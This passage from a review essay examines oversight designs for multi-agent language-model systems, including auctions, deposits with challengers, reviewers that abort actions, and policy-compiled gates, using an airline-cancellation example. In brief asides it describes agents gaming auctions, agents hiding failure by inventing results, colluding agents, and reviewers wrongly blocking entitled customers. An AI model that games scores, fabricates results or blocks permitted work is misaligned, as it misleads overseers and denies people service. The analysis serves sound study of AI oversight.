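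With four Qwen3 models of different sizes, this method was 3.5 points more accurate on search tasks than the largest model alone and cost 42% less. On coding tasks, it was 2.7 points more accurate and cost 25% less. The savings are possible because the smallest model performed nearly as well as the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, though far worse on those that take up to an hour.

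This auction is close to deliberation because its bids are proposals that other agents read before anyone acts. If A proposes to cancel the booking because illness is a covered reason, B can point out the missing insurance. However, the memory records which plans won and lost auctions, so agents may learn to write plans that score well without learning which plans work.

In Agora, the system of Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, the bid is a number:

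bid = (calibrated confidence)^γ − β × cost.

The exponent γ reduces the difference between high confidences, and β sets how much cost matters. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, B bids 0.82 if its confidence is 0.90 and its cost is 0.8. C has a confidence of 0.85 and a cost of 0.1, so it bids 0.84 and gets the task. C incurs no penalty if it fails.

Calibration matters more here than the auction. The table shows percentages for the better of two models alone and for an auction between the two.

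| Test | Better model alone | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Exam questions | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Questions about research papers | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the better model on four of the five tests because it favored the more overconfident model. Calibrating each model's confidence against its past accuracy corrected this. Part of the remaining gain on the exam questions came from splitting each problem into steps, which raised the single model's accuracy to 70.0% without an auction. The auction reached 71.9% when the calibration program received the correct answers as it went along. Without that feedback it reached 70.7%, so the auction added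 less than a point.

An operator that already has such calibration data can assign the task to the agent with the best record on similar cases, so it does not need the agents to stake anything. Agora does essentially this.

### Buying a task and selling it on

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents again face real gains and losses. An agent buys the task in its current state, does some work on it and sells the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward. Each agent has a small network that chooses its bids and is trained on its profits, while the language model that does the work stays unchanged. Like WALLA, the design can therefore respond to losses without assuming that a language model cares about them.

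Agents need some strategy when bidding because the winner pays its full bid. If B expects 10 from taking over a case and bids 10, it makes no profit. If it bids 7, it keeps 3 if it wins but risks losing the auction to C. The network learns from wins and losses how far below the expected value it can bid.

When B has no competitor, it can bid almost nothing. A then earns too little to cover its costs and drops out. In a simulated translation market with one agent on each route, Gemp and colleagues found that this spread backwards until the whole market failed, unless the operator subsidised the sellers. Two competing agents per route prevented the failure with some bidding methods, and four prevented it with all of them. The airline's agents would have the same problem if each had a job that the others couldn't do, though dividing work this way is a common reason to use several agents.

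Exact copies cause the opposite problem, because they value a case equally and bid its full value, so none of them makes a profit. An independent company would have no reason to enter such a market, but an airline that runs all the agents itself could make them take part.

In a test on answering questions from separate collections of documents, the market was right 73.4% of the time. A single agent on the same model was right 48.4% of the time at a third of the market's cost, and one on a stronger model was right 78.8% of the time at ten times the market's cost. But these results depend on the bidding method. With another standard learning algorithm, the market was right only 40.0% of the time, less often than the single agent on the same model.

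In this test, a central model also scored each agent's relevance before the agents bid. This scoring was expensive and was already much of the work of deciding who should act. On a different question-answering test, the market and a single agent using the same model were almost equally accurate, at 85.0% and 84.8%, but the market cost about eight times as much when the central model's work was included.

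The most useful result for deliberation comes from Gemp and colleagues, who ran an auction on mathematics problems in which separate agents bid to check, improve or submit an answer. A further step took place only if an agent valued it more than submitting the answer as it stood. The auction got 74.83% of problems right, with an average of 0.28 improvements per problem. Always making two improvements got 71.80% right, and letting a language model decide when to continue got 72.59% right with 0.24 improvements. Bids can help identify which cases deserve a second look, which was difficult with disagreement alone, though here too a central assessor supplied some of the information.

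### Whether an agent knows what to bid

Language models that set their own bids need accurate estimates of their chance of success and the cost of the attempt. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models for both estimates before the models tried to fix 93 real software faults.

They then used the answers in a simulated auction. For each task, a model offered to do the work at the price where it expected to break even:

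price = (cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is its stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failing. The buyer's limit was a random amount between $0 and $1. The model got the job if its price was below the limit, and it was paid the limit if it succeeded, so it had no reason to misstate its price.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
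| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions because it was more confident. Even with no running costs, a model that puts its chance of success below two thirds needs more than $1 to break even, so it can never win. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than they would have by always guessing their own average success rate.

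The models were even worse at predicting how many tokens they would use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000. However, the models attempted the tasks with a command line, test results and several chances to revise, and the published description of the forecasting prompt doesn't mention any of these. This could explain some of the low token estimates and some of the GPT models' caution.

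Gemini had the highest reported profit in the simulation, at $0.303 per task. That seems too high if Gemini paid $2 for every failure. At its overall failure rate, the penalties alone would have averaged about $0.33 per task, against payments of roughly $0.40. The shares of auctions won are therefore more reliable evidence than the profits.

Telling each model its own past success rate made its forecasts more accurate, but average profit barely changed ($0.082 compared with $0.085). In a live test on 50 tasks, agents solved 23 when they bid for the tasks and 27 when a single model assigned them. An earlier run of the same bidding system had solved 29, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that bidding chose agents better than the single model did.

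An agent may also know what a task is worth and still bid a different amount. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the item is worth 90 to an agent, bidding 90 is always at least as good as any other bid. A lower bid cannot reduce the price and may lose the item, while a higher bid can only add wins at a price of 90 or more. Economists call such an auction strategy-proof.

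In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) told three agents what an item was worth to each of them and had them bid under this rule. The agent with the highest value, 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials when it ran on Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, but their average was within a point of 90.

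The right agent won every auction with both models because the next-highest value was only 65. If that value had been 80, a bid of 75 could have lost. An operator that looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the two models. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest checking the bids again whenever the model behind an agent changes. An operator can do this only in tests where it knows the true values.

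### A deposit that a challenger can claim

With a deposit, any loss comes after the action instead of before it. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) describes a procedure in which an agent posts a deposit and submits its work with supporting evidence. For a fixed period, anyone may dispute the work by presenting counter-evidence and posting a deposit of their own. A judge, or a group of judges voting with hidden ballots, then decides the dispute. If the challenge succeeds, the agent forfeits its deposit and the challenger receives a reward. Judges post deposits too, and anyone may challenge their ruling before a new judge. The process ends when a decision goes unchallenged for a full period.

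This procedure is only a proposal. Shi and Joo support it with an economic argument and possible uses, such as software contributions and audits, but not with an experiment.

A deposit with a challenge period suits actions that can be delayed. If the airline holds each refund until the challenge period ends, a successful challenge stops the payment. If the airline pays immediately, the deposit only penalises the mistake, and someone still has to correct it.

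To see how large the deposit must be, let g be what an agent gains from bad work, such as approving a cancellation without reading the record. Let p be the probability that a challenger exposes the bad work. If exposed, the agent loses both the gain and the deposit D. Its average profit from bad work is

(1 − p)g − pD,

which is negative only if

D > g(1 − p)/p.

If the gain is 2 and one case in ten is exposed, the deposit must exceed 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. If half of the cases are exposed, any deposit over 2 is enough. Better detection can therefore make a very large deposit unnecessary.

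Shi and Joo state a different condition, which makes a challenge profitable. If checking costs F and the work is wrong with probability P, a challenger who wins the deposit D when the work is wrong breaks even at D = F/P. They conclude that every error then attracts a challenger, so honest work is the only rational choice. But they use the same symbol for the probability that work is wrong and the probability that someone exposes wrong work. When the two are separated, deposits that discourage bad work also make checking less profitable, because errors become rarer. If one decision in a hundred is wrong and a check costs 1, a challenger that checks decisions at random needs deposits above 100 to make a profit. With smaller deposits, challengers stop checking and bad work becomes profitable again.

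Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may lose interest, and suggest paying some of them regardless of what they find. An airline that audits a random tenth of its cases does the same. If the auditor always recognises a breach, p is at least 0.1 even with no other challenger.

### Judges, owners and wealth

A judge will sometimes rule against honest work. Let f be the probability that an honest agent loses its deposit in this way. Good work now has an expected cost of fD, so honesty pays better than bad work only if

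D > g(1 − p)/(p − f).

If f is 0.05 in the earlier example, the deposit has to exceed 36 instead of 18, and honest agents lose an average of about 1.8 per case. If f is as large as p, no deposit is large enough, because honest agents lose theirs as often as dishonest ones.

When given the policy document, the stronger of Im's language model judges marked most of the correct conversations as failures, so it would have taken deposits from many honest agents. Shi and Joo propose appeals to correct bad rulings, and call for independent and diverse judges. An appeal helps only if the second judge doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, and Kohli's models lacked that independence. For cancellations, a program that compares the booking fields with the policy would be more reliable on most points, leaving the language model only questions such as whether an illness is covered.

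Deposits may also fail if one company owns both the agent that submits bad work and the agent that first exposes it. If the second agent receives the whole deposit, the company loses nothing. The operator can prevent this by keeping part of each forfeited deposit. If it keeps half, the company loses that half, but outside challengers earn less for finding errors, and the deposit has to be twice as large for the company to lose the original amount.

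Bids have a similar weakness, because colluding agents can move money among themselves without changing their total. In the chain where A gained 2 and B gained 3, B could have bid 9 instead of 7. A would then have gained 4 and B only 1, but an owner of both would still have made 5. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that payments within a group cancel out, so bankruptcy removes colluding agents only if every group of them that could survive loses money to outsiders. A profitable group can last and may become a monopoly. Gemp and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work.

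Wealth could also protect agents that were lucky early on. A new agent with 10 points cannot post a deposit of 18, however good its judgement is. In Economy of Minds, this is less of a problem because a rich agent cannot raise its bid, and every newcomer wins its first auction. Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to every tool to their financial test. The number of copies of this agent rose briefly, then fell back to one, while the specialists grew in number. This was one test with one kind of newcomer, and the system still chose whose prompts to copy based on wealth. With deposits, an operator could give new agents a starting balance, but would then have to stop owners from abandoning failed agents to collect another balance.

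Deposits can drive careful agents away from hard cases. If an agent makes an honest mistake in a fifth of hard cases and a challenger exposes a tenth of those mistakes, it loses an average of 0.36 per hard case from a deposit of 18. If it makes mistakes in only a fiftieth of easy cases, it loses 0.036 per easy case. Unless hard cases pay more, an agent that understands its limits will leave them to one that doesn't. The penalty in Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation had this effect on GPT-5.2, which won few auctions for tasks it could usually solve.

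Shi and Joo suggest letting competing agents set the deposit for each task according to its risk and ambiguity. This may work when the agents estimate their chances well, but overconfident agents will still offer too much. An airline can also learn from the lack of a willing agent. If no agent will put down a deposit to cancel a booking, the software should leave the booking unchanged while it asks for the missing facts or, where policy allows, passes the case to a person.

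## Approving, revising or withholding a proposed action

If no agent will back a cancellation with a deposit, the software can keep the booking. But most proposals have at least one supporter, and many systems use no stakes, so the outcome depends on a decision rule. Premise 5 is that this rule leads to better actions. A fair test of that premise has to count both the right and the wrong actions the rule stops.

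A system can respond to a proposed action in four ways. It can approve the action, which the software then carries out. It can return the proposal to the agent for revision, with reasons. It can abort, which blocks the action and leaves the request unfulfilled. It can also defer the decision to a person or a stronger system.

### When an action is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the airline 400 and passing a case to a person costs 10. If p is the probability that the cancellation is wrong, acting costs 400p on average. Acting is cheaper than passing the case on only if p is below 10/400, or 2.5%.

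This assumes the person never makes a mistake. If the person wrongly cancels in 1% of cases, the expected loss from deferring is 10 + 0.01 × 400 = 14, and the limit rises to 3.5%.

Aborting is free only if the action was wrong. If turning away an entitled customer costs 50, the expected cost of aborting is 50(1 − p), which is less than the deferral cost of 10 when p is above 80%. The airline should therefore approve the action when p is below 2.5%, abort it when p is above 80%, and defer in between. If it has nobody to defer to, it should approve whenever 400p is less than 50(1 − p), which raises the approval limit to 11.1%.

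Even a unanimous panel can fail the 2.5% test. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. At that error rate, a cancellation would have an expected loss of 36.4, more than three times that of deferring. Among the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues tested, about one in seven unanimous answers was wrong. Agents may do better on bookings than on these questions, but the airline would have to measure that before relying on their agreement.

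A reviewer also has to be very accurate. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed cancellations are wrong, and the reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It then approves 76 right cancellations and two wrong ones, so 2.6% of the approved cancellations are wrong, just over the limit.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, give a formula that helps to decide when a revision is worthwhile. If a revision fixes a share f of wrong proposals and breaks a share b of right ones, the probability of error afterwards is

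p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose p is 10%. A revision that fixes 60% of the errors and breaks 2% of the right proposals lowers p to 5.8%, but the airline should still defer, so the effort spent on the revision is wasted. A revision that fixes 90% and breaks 0.5% lowers p to 1.45%. The average loss from acting is then 5.8, so the revision is worth up to 4.2. The weaker revision could also be useful if a further review can pick out the proposals that are now safe.

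### A reviewer for critical actions only

Yang and colleagues built NOD, a system named after its three agents, the Navigator, the Operator and the Director. After every message or tool result, the Navigator rewrites a structured record of the task, including the customer's goal, constraints, missing information and progress. The Operator uses this record to talk to the customer and propose actions.

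The Director reviews only critical actions. In the airline tests, these are booking, cancelling, sending a compensation certificate, and changing flights, passengers or bags. The Director compares each proposal with the record, the conversation and the policy. If it answers REVISE, the Navigator corrects the record and the Operator tries again. If it answers ABORT, the software blocks the action.

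Yang and colleagues tested NOD on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. The Navigator and Operator ran on one of six open models, while the Director ran on GPT-5.1, a stronger model. The table shows percentages averaged over the six models. Precision is again the share of executed critical actions that were correct.

| | Retail: tasks completed | Retail: precision | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: precision |
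|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 40.7 | 78.9 | 34.2 | 80.5 |
| Three proposals and a vote | 38.8 | 81.2 | 36.0 | 81.8 |
| NOD with a Director no stronger than the Operator | 47.4 | 81.6 | 40.0 | 90.1 |
| NOD | 54.9 | 88.2 | 43.8 | 92.0 |

NOD completed more tasks and made fewer wrong changes than a single agent, while voting on separate proposals helped little. This is good evidence that some form of review before an action can improve results when actions change records.

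NOD does not make the actions safe enough at the airline's assumed costs. About 11.8% of the critical actions it executed in the retail domain were still wrong, as were 8.0% in the airline domain. Its lowest error rate with any one model in either domain was 3.6%. The only tested system with an error rate below 2.5% was a single GPT-5.1 agent that could abstain. In the airline domain, 2.3% of its critical actions were wrong, but it completed 41.3% of the tasks, compared with 52.0% for the same model without the option to abstain.

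### What produced the improvement

NOD differs from a single agent in several ways. Yang and colleagues separated these differences by removing or replacing parts of the system, using only the four Qwen models of the six. The table shows their averaged results as percentages. Coverage is the share of the tasks' required critical actions that the system carried out correctly.

| | Retail: completed | Retail: precision | Retail: coverage | Airline: completed | Airline: precision | Airline: coverage |
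|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.2 | 77.4 | 60.4 | 35.2 | 82.0 | 70.3 |
| Task record, no Director | 50.0 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 39.3 | 82.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.1 only rebuilds the record | 52.9 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 39.2 | 84.8 | 72.1 |
| Director on the same Qwen model | 48.8 | 78.8 | 65.8 | 39.8 | 88.2 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Director that cannot abort | 55.2 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 46.5 | 90.1 | 72.5 |
| Full NOD | 53.4 | 87.4 | 67.6 | 43.7 | 91.5 | 62.7 |

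In retail, most of the gain in completed tasks came from the task record, which involves no critique. The record helped most in long conversations, where a single agent is more likely to lose track of what the customer asked for. In the longest third of airline conversations, it raised the completion rate from 17.6% to 29.4%.

In one variant, GPT-5.1 rebuilt the record wherever a Director would have demanded a revision, but did not tell the other agents that anything was wrong. When it also told them to revise, completion rose by another 2.3 points in retail and 7.3 points in airline. This is some of the clearest evidence that an explicit objection can help.

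The reviewer also had to be stronger than the agent it reviewed. Compared with the task record alone, adding a Director on the same Qwen model as the agent lowered completion by 1.2 points in retail and raised it by 0.5 in airline. It improved airline precision but reduced coverage. Yang and colleagues cite the same-model system's lead over a plain agent as evidence for its design, including selective review. But the comparison with the record alone suggests that, for completed tasks, nearly all of that lead came from the record.

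In another test, every role ran on GPT-5.1. Completion rose from 60.8% to 69.3% in retail and from 52.0% to 54.0% in airline, which shows that the design can help a strong model too. But the record and the Director were added together, so the review may have contributed little here as well.

### What the reviewer blocked

The power to abort raised precision but lowered completion and coverage. We can roughly estimate the effect by treating the averages for the Qwen models as if they came from one pool of actions. For every 100 critical actions that the retail tasks required, adding ABORT removed about eight wrong actions and four right ones. In the airline tasks, it removed about two wrong actions and ten right ones.

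If a wrong action counts as a loss of 400 and a missed one as a loss of 50, the power to abort reduces the total loss in both domains. In the airline domain, it would stop doing so if the loss from a missed action were more than about a fifth of the loss from a wrong one.

Some of NOD's success on the airline tasks may come from acting less. With Ministral-3-14B, completion rose from 21.3% to 40.7%, while coverage fell from 85.8% to 61.3%. The plain agent had been making many changes it should not have made. On the original τ-bench, an agent that did nothing would have scored 38% on the airline tasks, so an average of 43.8% is less impressive than the improvement over a single agent makes it seem.

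Yang and colleagues report that the agents had already taken a wrong critical action in 93.9% of the retail conversations with an ABORT and 71.1% of those in airline. This suggests that the Director often stepped in when conversations were going badly, but also that it did so late. The figures don't show whether the blocked action itself was wrong, and Yang and colleagues did not directly count how often the Director blocked a correct one.

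In the failure analysis, GPT-5.1 labeled each failed conversation by its main cause, and a manual check agreed with 91 of 100 labels. On the Qwen models, policy violations fell from 20.6% to 9.2% of conversations in retail and from 31.7% to 10.5% in airline. But failures outside the three reported categories rose from about 15% to 26% of conversations in retail and from 14% to 30% in airline.

According to the labelling instructions, these other failures can include a "safe" ending in which the system blocked a flawed attempt at a request the policy allowed. The database is unharmed, but the customer does not get a change she was entitled to.

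Making the Director stricter had similar effects. With Qwen3-14B, moving from the most lenient to the strictest instructions raised retail precision from 83.4% to 87.7% and lowered completion from 50.9% to 45.3%. Stricter instructions also led to more aborts in retail. Yang and colleagues say the same happened in the airline domain, but their figures show that the lenient Director aborted most often there.

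Another language model played the customer in these tests, and the choice of model also affected the results. Qwen3-32B normally played the customer and often left out details it had already mentioned. When GPT-5.1 played the customer and repeated important constraints, NOD's lead over a single Qwen3-14B agent in retail fell from 7.5 points to 4.4.

Limiting the review to critical actions kept it fairly rare. Across all six models, the Director reviewed about 27% of agent turns in retail and 18% in airline. Conversations had 13% more agent turns in retail and 24% more in airline than with a single agent. Yang and colleagues measured this overhead in turns, but not in money or waiting time. The Navigator adds to the overhead because it rewrites the full record at every turn.

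A review of critical actions can also miss bad service. In one published conversation, a customer wanted to exchange earbuds for a cheaper pair and get the difference back. The single agent invented a payment method, received an error and transferred the customer. NOD sent the refund to the correct gift card, and Yang and colleagues present the case as a success. But NOD's agent repeatedly and wrongly told the customer that the card's $17 balance was too low to receive a $26.48 refund. It also asked for final confirmation only after the exchange had gone through.

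More seriously, wrongful refusals and unnecessary transfers never reach the Director, because neither is on the list of critical actions. If A refused a customer who did have insurance, B would have no chance to object.

### Checks compiled from the policy

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that reviews some of these endings as well as changes to records. It also uses ordinary code for part of the review. Before any customer arrives, a language model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a program that checks facts in the booking records.

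For a cancellation, the questions include whether the customer asked for it and whether she confirmed it. The rule also requires at least one valid ground, such as a business ticket or an insured reason. In the running example, the program can determine from the booking record that the customer has no valid ground and reject A's proposal without anyone having to persuade C.

A separate model called Kev answers the questions that depend on the conversation. It returns a probability for each possible answer, without an explanation, and the gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the program finds a violation or the answers fail the rule, the agent gets the reasons and may revise its proposal.

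This threshold is much more lenient than the expected-cost rule. The gate accepts a 40% probability from Kev that the customer confirmed the cancellation, whereas the expected-cost rule, with accurate probabilities and the airline's costs, would require at least 97.5%. The lenient threshold avoids false alarms but lets many errors through. On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev's questions flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and two of the 159 right ones.

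The code checks can catch more errors, but neither method catches them all. Of the 101 wrong calls, 42 passed all the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy better than they covered what the customer wanted. Cancelling the wrong one of two eligible bookings might be such an error.

JevAct also limits revisions. After two rejected proposals for a change, the software carries out the next one without checking it. This prevents an endless loop, but it also means that if an agent keeps proposing a wrong cancellation, the software will eventually carry it out. Deferring at that point would be safer for a critical action.

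In the airline tests, the gate raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs from 56.7% to 59.7%, averaged over six models. Four models improved and two got worse. A test of the gate's parts used GPT-4.1 as the agent and ran each of the 50 tasks once.

| Check before a change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |
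| Every change flagged once, whether right or wrong | 50.0% |

Most of this improvement came from the code. The run covered only 50 tasks, but the result fits the earlier argument that objections are most useful when they refer to something that can be checked.

Flagging everything did not help GPT-4.1, so it seems to have needed a real reason to revise. But in a later test with gpt-oss-120b, flagging changes at random helped as much as the full gate, raising the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%. An evaluation that only compares results with and without a reviewer could therefore mistake the benefit of a second attempt for the benefit of good critique.

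The strongest results came from telecom support, where agents often gave up too early. Before an agent transferred the customer to a person or said that nothing more could be done, JevAct checked whether the agent had tried the required troubleshooting steps. All eight models improved, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. But the gain disappeared when a different language model played the customer.

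In a replay of 609 of these endings, the check named 319 of the 533 fixes that the agent still needed to make, but also 193 of 245 that the task did not need. These false alarms may do little harm here because an extra troubleshooting step only takes some time. In the airline domain, the same kind of check would have flagged 26% of the transfers in conversations that had otherwise succeeded, so the researchers switched it off there.

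Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per task with GPT-4.1 as the airline agent, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answered the questions instead of Kev. These estimates exclude the agent's own costs, and the paper leaves measuring the total waiting time to future work.

### Critics and release gates in science

Similarly, a scientific simulation can finish without an error message and still give a wrong result. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, use a committee of critics to review each part of a simulation. For the main simulation program, LAMMPS, the critics read the agent's script before the script uses any computing time.

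The committee consists of two GPT-5 critics, each of which votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. Malicious means that the agent knows it has failed and is trying to hide this, for example by inventing results. One Malicious vote fails the task. Work goes back for revision if one critic votes Reject or if more than half of the critics, which here means both, vote Concern. If the critics still demand changes after the permitted revisions, that part of the work fails, whereas JevAct lets the next proposal through.

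Park and colleagues generated 100 scripts for each setting. On a thermal conductivity task, adding the critics raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%. The agent often left out an option needed to calculate the heat flow, and the critics noticed the omission by comparing the script with the manual. On a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%.

These critics ran on a stronger model than the agent, as NOD's Director did. The tests also add or remove the whole committee, so they don't show whether two critics are better than one. Of 30 complete runs with real simulations, 22 had no errors, four had harmless errors, and four produced plausible but wrong results. Nothing in those four results showed that they were wrong, so a researcher would still have to check every finished result.

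Acharya and colleagues give a language model much less power. In their system, a controller decides whether to release the results of a scientific workflow. The language model can withhold a result that the controller would release, but it can't release one that the controller has blocked.

They tested this on 60 runs of two workflows. Most of the runs had deliberately inserted faults, and each run was meant to produce two results. The table shows what happened without the language model. The loss is the cost of running the workflow plus a penalty of 30 for each result without a valid release and another 150 for each invalid release. The penalties come from the paper, and the totals are calculated from its figures.

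| Rule | Valid results available, of 120 | Invalid results released | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything after a failed check | 48 | 0 | 49.0 |
| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 43.5 |
| Repair failures, with no extra checks | 83 | 37 | 122.1 |
| Release if the estimated risk is low | 100 | 0 | 29.7 |
| Check every result | 112 | 0 | 29.2 |

With these penalties, a result is worth releasing only if its probability of being invalid is below 30/180, or one sixth. Estimating the risk avoided 31% of the extra checks but withheld more valid results, so the total loss was almost the same as when checking everything. A version of the estimate that ignored earlier workflow steps released nothing invalid, but it withheld nearly every result from one of the two workflows, including all 20 that had no fault.

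Adding a language model as a reviewer brought no measurable benefit. It approved every result it saw, largely because the controller had already removed those with known problems and its instructions were then to approve. Under an earlier version of the instructions, it answered "uncertain" whenever optional checks were missing, and one of the systems released nothing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a language model can find errors, but it does show that a mandatory check can prevent harm even if the reviewer approves everything.

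### A budget for wrong actions

The expected-cost rule needs a reliable probability that the action is wrong, but none of these verdicts comes with one. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate this probability from earlier debates with known outcomes.

After each round, one system summarises the debate so far in a few numbers and finds the most similar earlier debates. It uses the share of those that had the right answer to calculate a cautious lower limit on the chance that the current answer is right. If this limit is above a chosen threshold, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise the debate can continue, and if the limit never passes the threshold, the system defers to a person.

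The limit has to be cautious because a few successful cases are weak evidence. By a binomial calculation, the airline would need 119 similar cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%. With one error among them, it would need 188 cases. Rare kinds of request may never reach these numbers, and the system should then keep deferring them.

The operator also declares a budget β, the largest rate of wrong actions it will accept. Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts:

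β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ allows for the chance that the calculated limit is wrong, α is the remaining risk when the system acts, and ε allows for information lost in summarising the debate. If the airline set β at 2.5% and reserved 0.5% each for δ and ε, it could accept a remaining risk, α, of at most 1.5%.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Similar earlier debates must be as reliable as the current one, within a stated margin, and the summary must not leave out too much. If the summary omits B's objection about the insurance, the debate may look like many others in which the agents were right to cancel. Wang and colleagues provide tests that can reveal when an assumption fails but can't prove that it holds.

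On six benchmarks, the method acted on up to 84% of cases, and up to 96% of its actions were correct. On the datasets meant to strain it, the method deferred rather than act on unreliable answers. Where it did act, it took only 9% to 12% of the number of wrong actions allowed.

How safe that is depends on the size of the budget, which Wang and colleagues set relative to how often the debates ended in a wrong answer. If the 84% and 96% come from the same benchmark, about 3.4% of all cases ended in a wrong action. Since that was 12% of the budget, the budget must have allowed wrong actions in about 28% of cases. An airline should base its budget on the cost of a mistake, because a wrong refund costs just as much when the cases are harder.

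With the same figures and the airline's assumed costs, automation would cost more than passing every case to a person. Out of 100 cases, the system would act on 84 and get about 3.4 wrong, at a cost of 1,344. Deferring the other 16 would cost 160, for a total of about 1,500. Passing all 100 to a person would cost 1,000. If a mistake cost 100 instead of 400, the system would be cheaper, at about 500.

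Wang and colleagues concede that a simple confidence threshold can select equally accurate cases if someone tunes it for each task afterwards. With their method, an operator can instead choose the budget and derive the threshold before using the system. This matters for an airline, which can't wait to see which refunds were wrong before deciding how cautious to be.

Other methods can set a threshold in advance. Acharya and colleagues mention conformal risk control, which can keep the expected loss below a chosen level if past and future cases are similar enough to be interchangeable. They do not claim this guarantee for their system, because its decisions affect which cases it later receives. Deliberating agents have the same difficulty. Changing their underlying model or instructions could also make earlier cases a poor guide, even if customers' requests stay the same.

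## Whole workflows and the comparison with one agent

Reviewing a single cancellation adds only one or two model calls. Serving a customer from start to finish can take dozens of steps, and a team of agents has to improve the results enough to justify the extra computation across all of them. Premise 6 is that using several agents improves the results more than giving the same budget to one agent would.

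*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between giving one agent more computation for the task (scaling up) and running more agents in parallel (scaling out). The better choice depends partly on how fast a single agent improves as its budget grows. Suppose one agent is wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of five such agents is wrong 16.3% of the time if their errors are independent, so one agent with five times the budget would have to remove almost half of its errors to do as well. But if their errors have the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, the majority's error rate is about 27% by the normal approximation. One agent could match that by removing about a tenth of its errors.

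*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied 67 models on tasks with checkable answers. Combining models rarely beat the best single model unless there was a strong signal of which model to trust on each question. The gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, not from adding more models.

In a workflow, agents can also divide the work, which offers a way to gain that a vote on one answer does not.

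### Five ways to organise the work

The most comprehensive comparison of teams with single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It compares five structures.

| Structure | How it works | Who criticises the work |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent plans, uses the tools and decides | Nobody else |
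| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the software joins their results together | Nobody |
| Centralised | An orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what they return | The orchestrator |
| Decentralised | Three agents work, read one another's results and debate for three rounds | The other agents |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange a few messages | Both |

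The decentralised structure is closest to the deliberation between A, B and C. The independent structure has proposals but no critique, and is weaker than a majority vote because nothing compares the three results.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two more. They tried five structures for each pairing of model and benchmark, which makes 260 configurations (180 + 80). The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by one agent and by the best and worst teams they report.

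| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised | 55, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised | 21, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised | 56, independent |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid | 44.4, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 35.0, independent | 27.8, centralised |
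| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid | 17.0, independent |

The study's best-known figures are relative changes. Performance rose 80.8% on financial research, from 34.9% to 63.1%, and fell 70.0% in Minecraft, from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average relative change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%.

Financial research suits a team because agents can read different sources at the same time. In one example, an agent working alone searched the sources one after another, first the news and then company filings. In the centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings and a third covered the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

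Critique accounts for only part of this gain. The independent team, whose agents never saw one another's work, solved about 20 percentage points more of the financial tasks than one agent did. Adding an orchestrator raised the share solved by another eight points.

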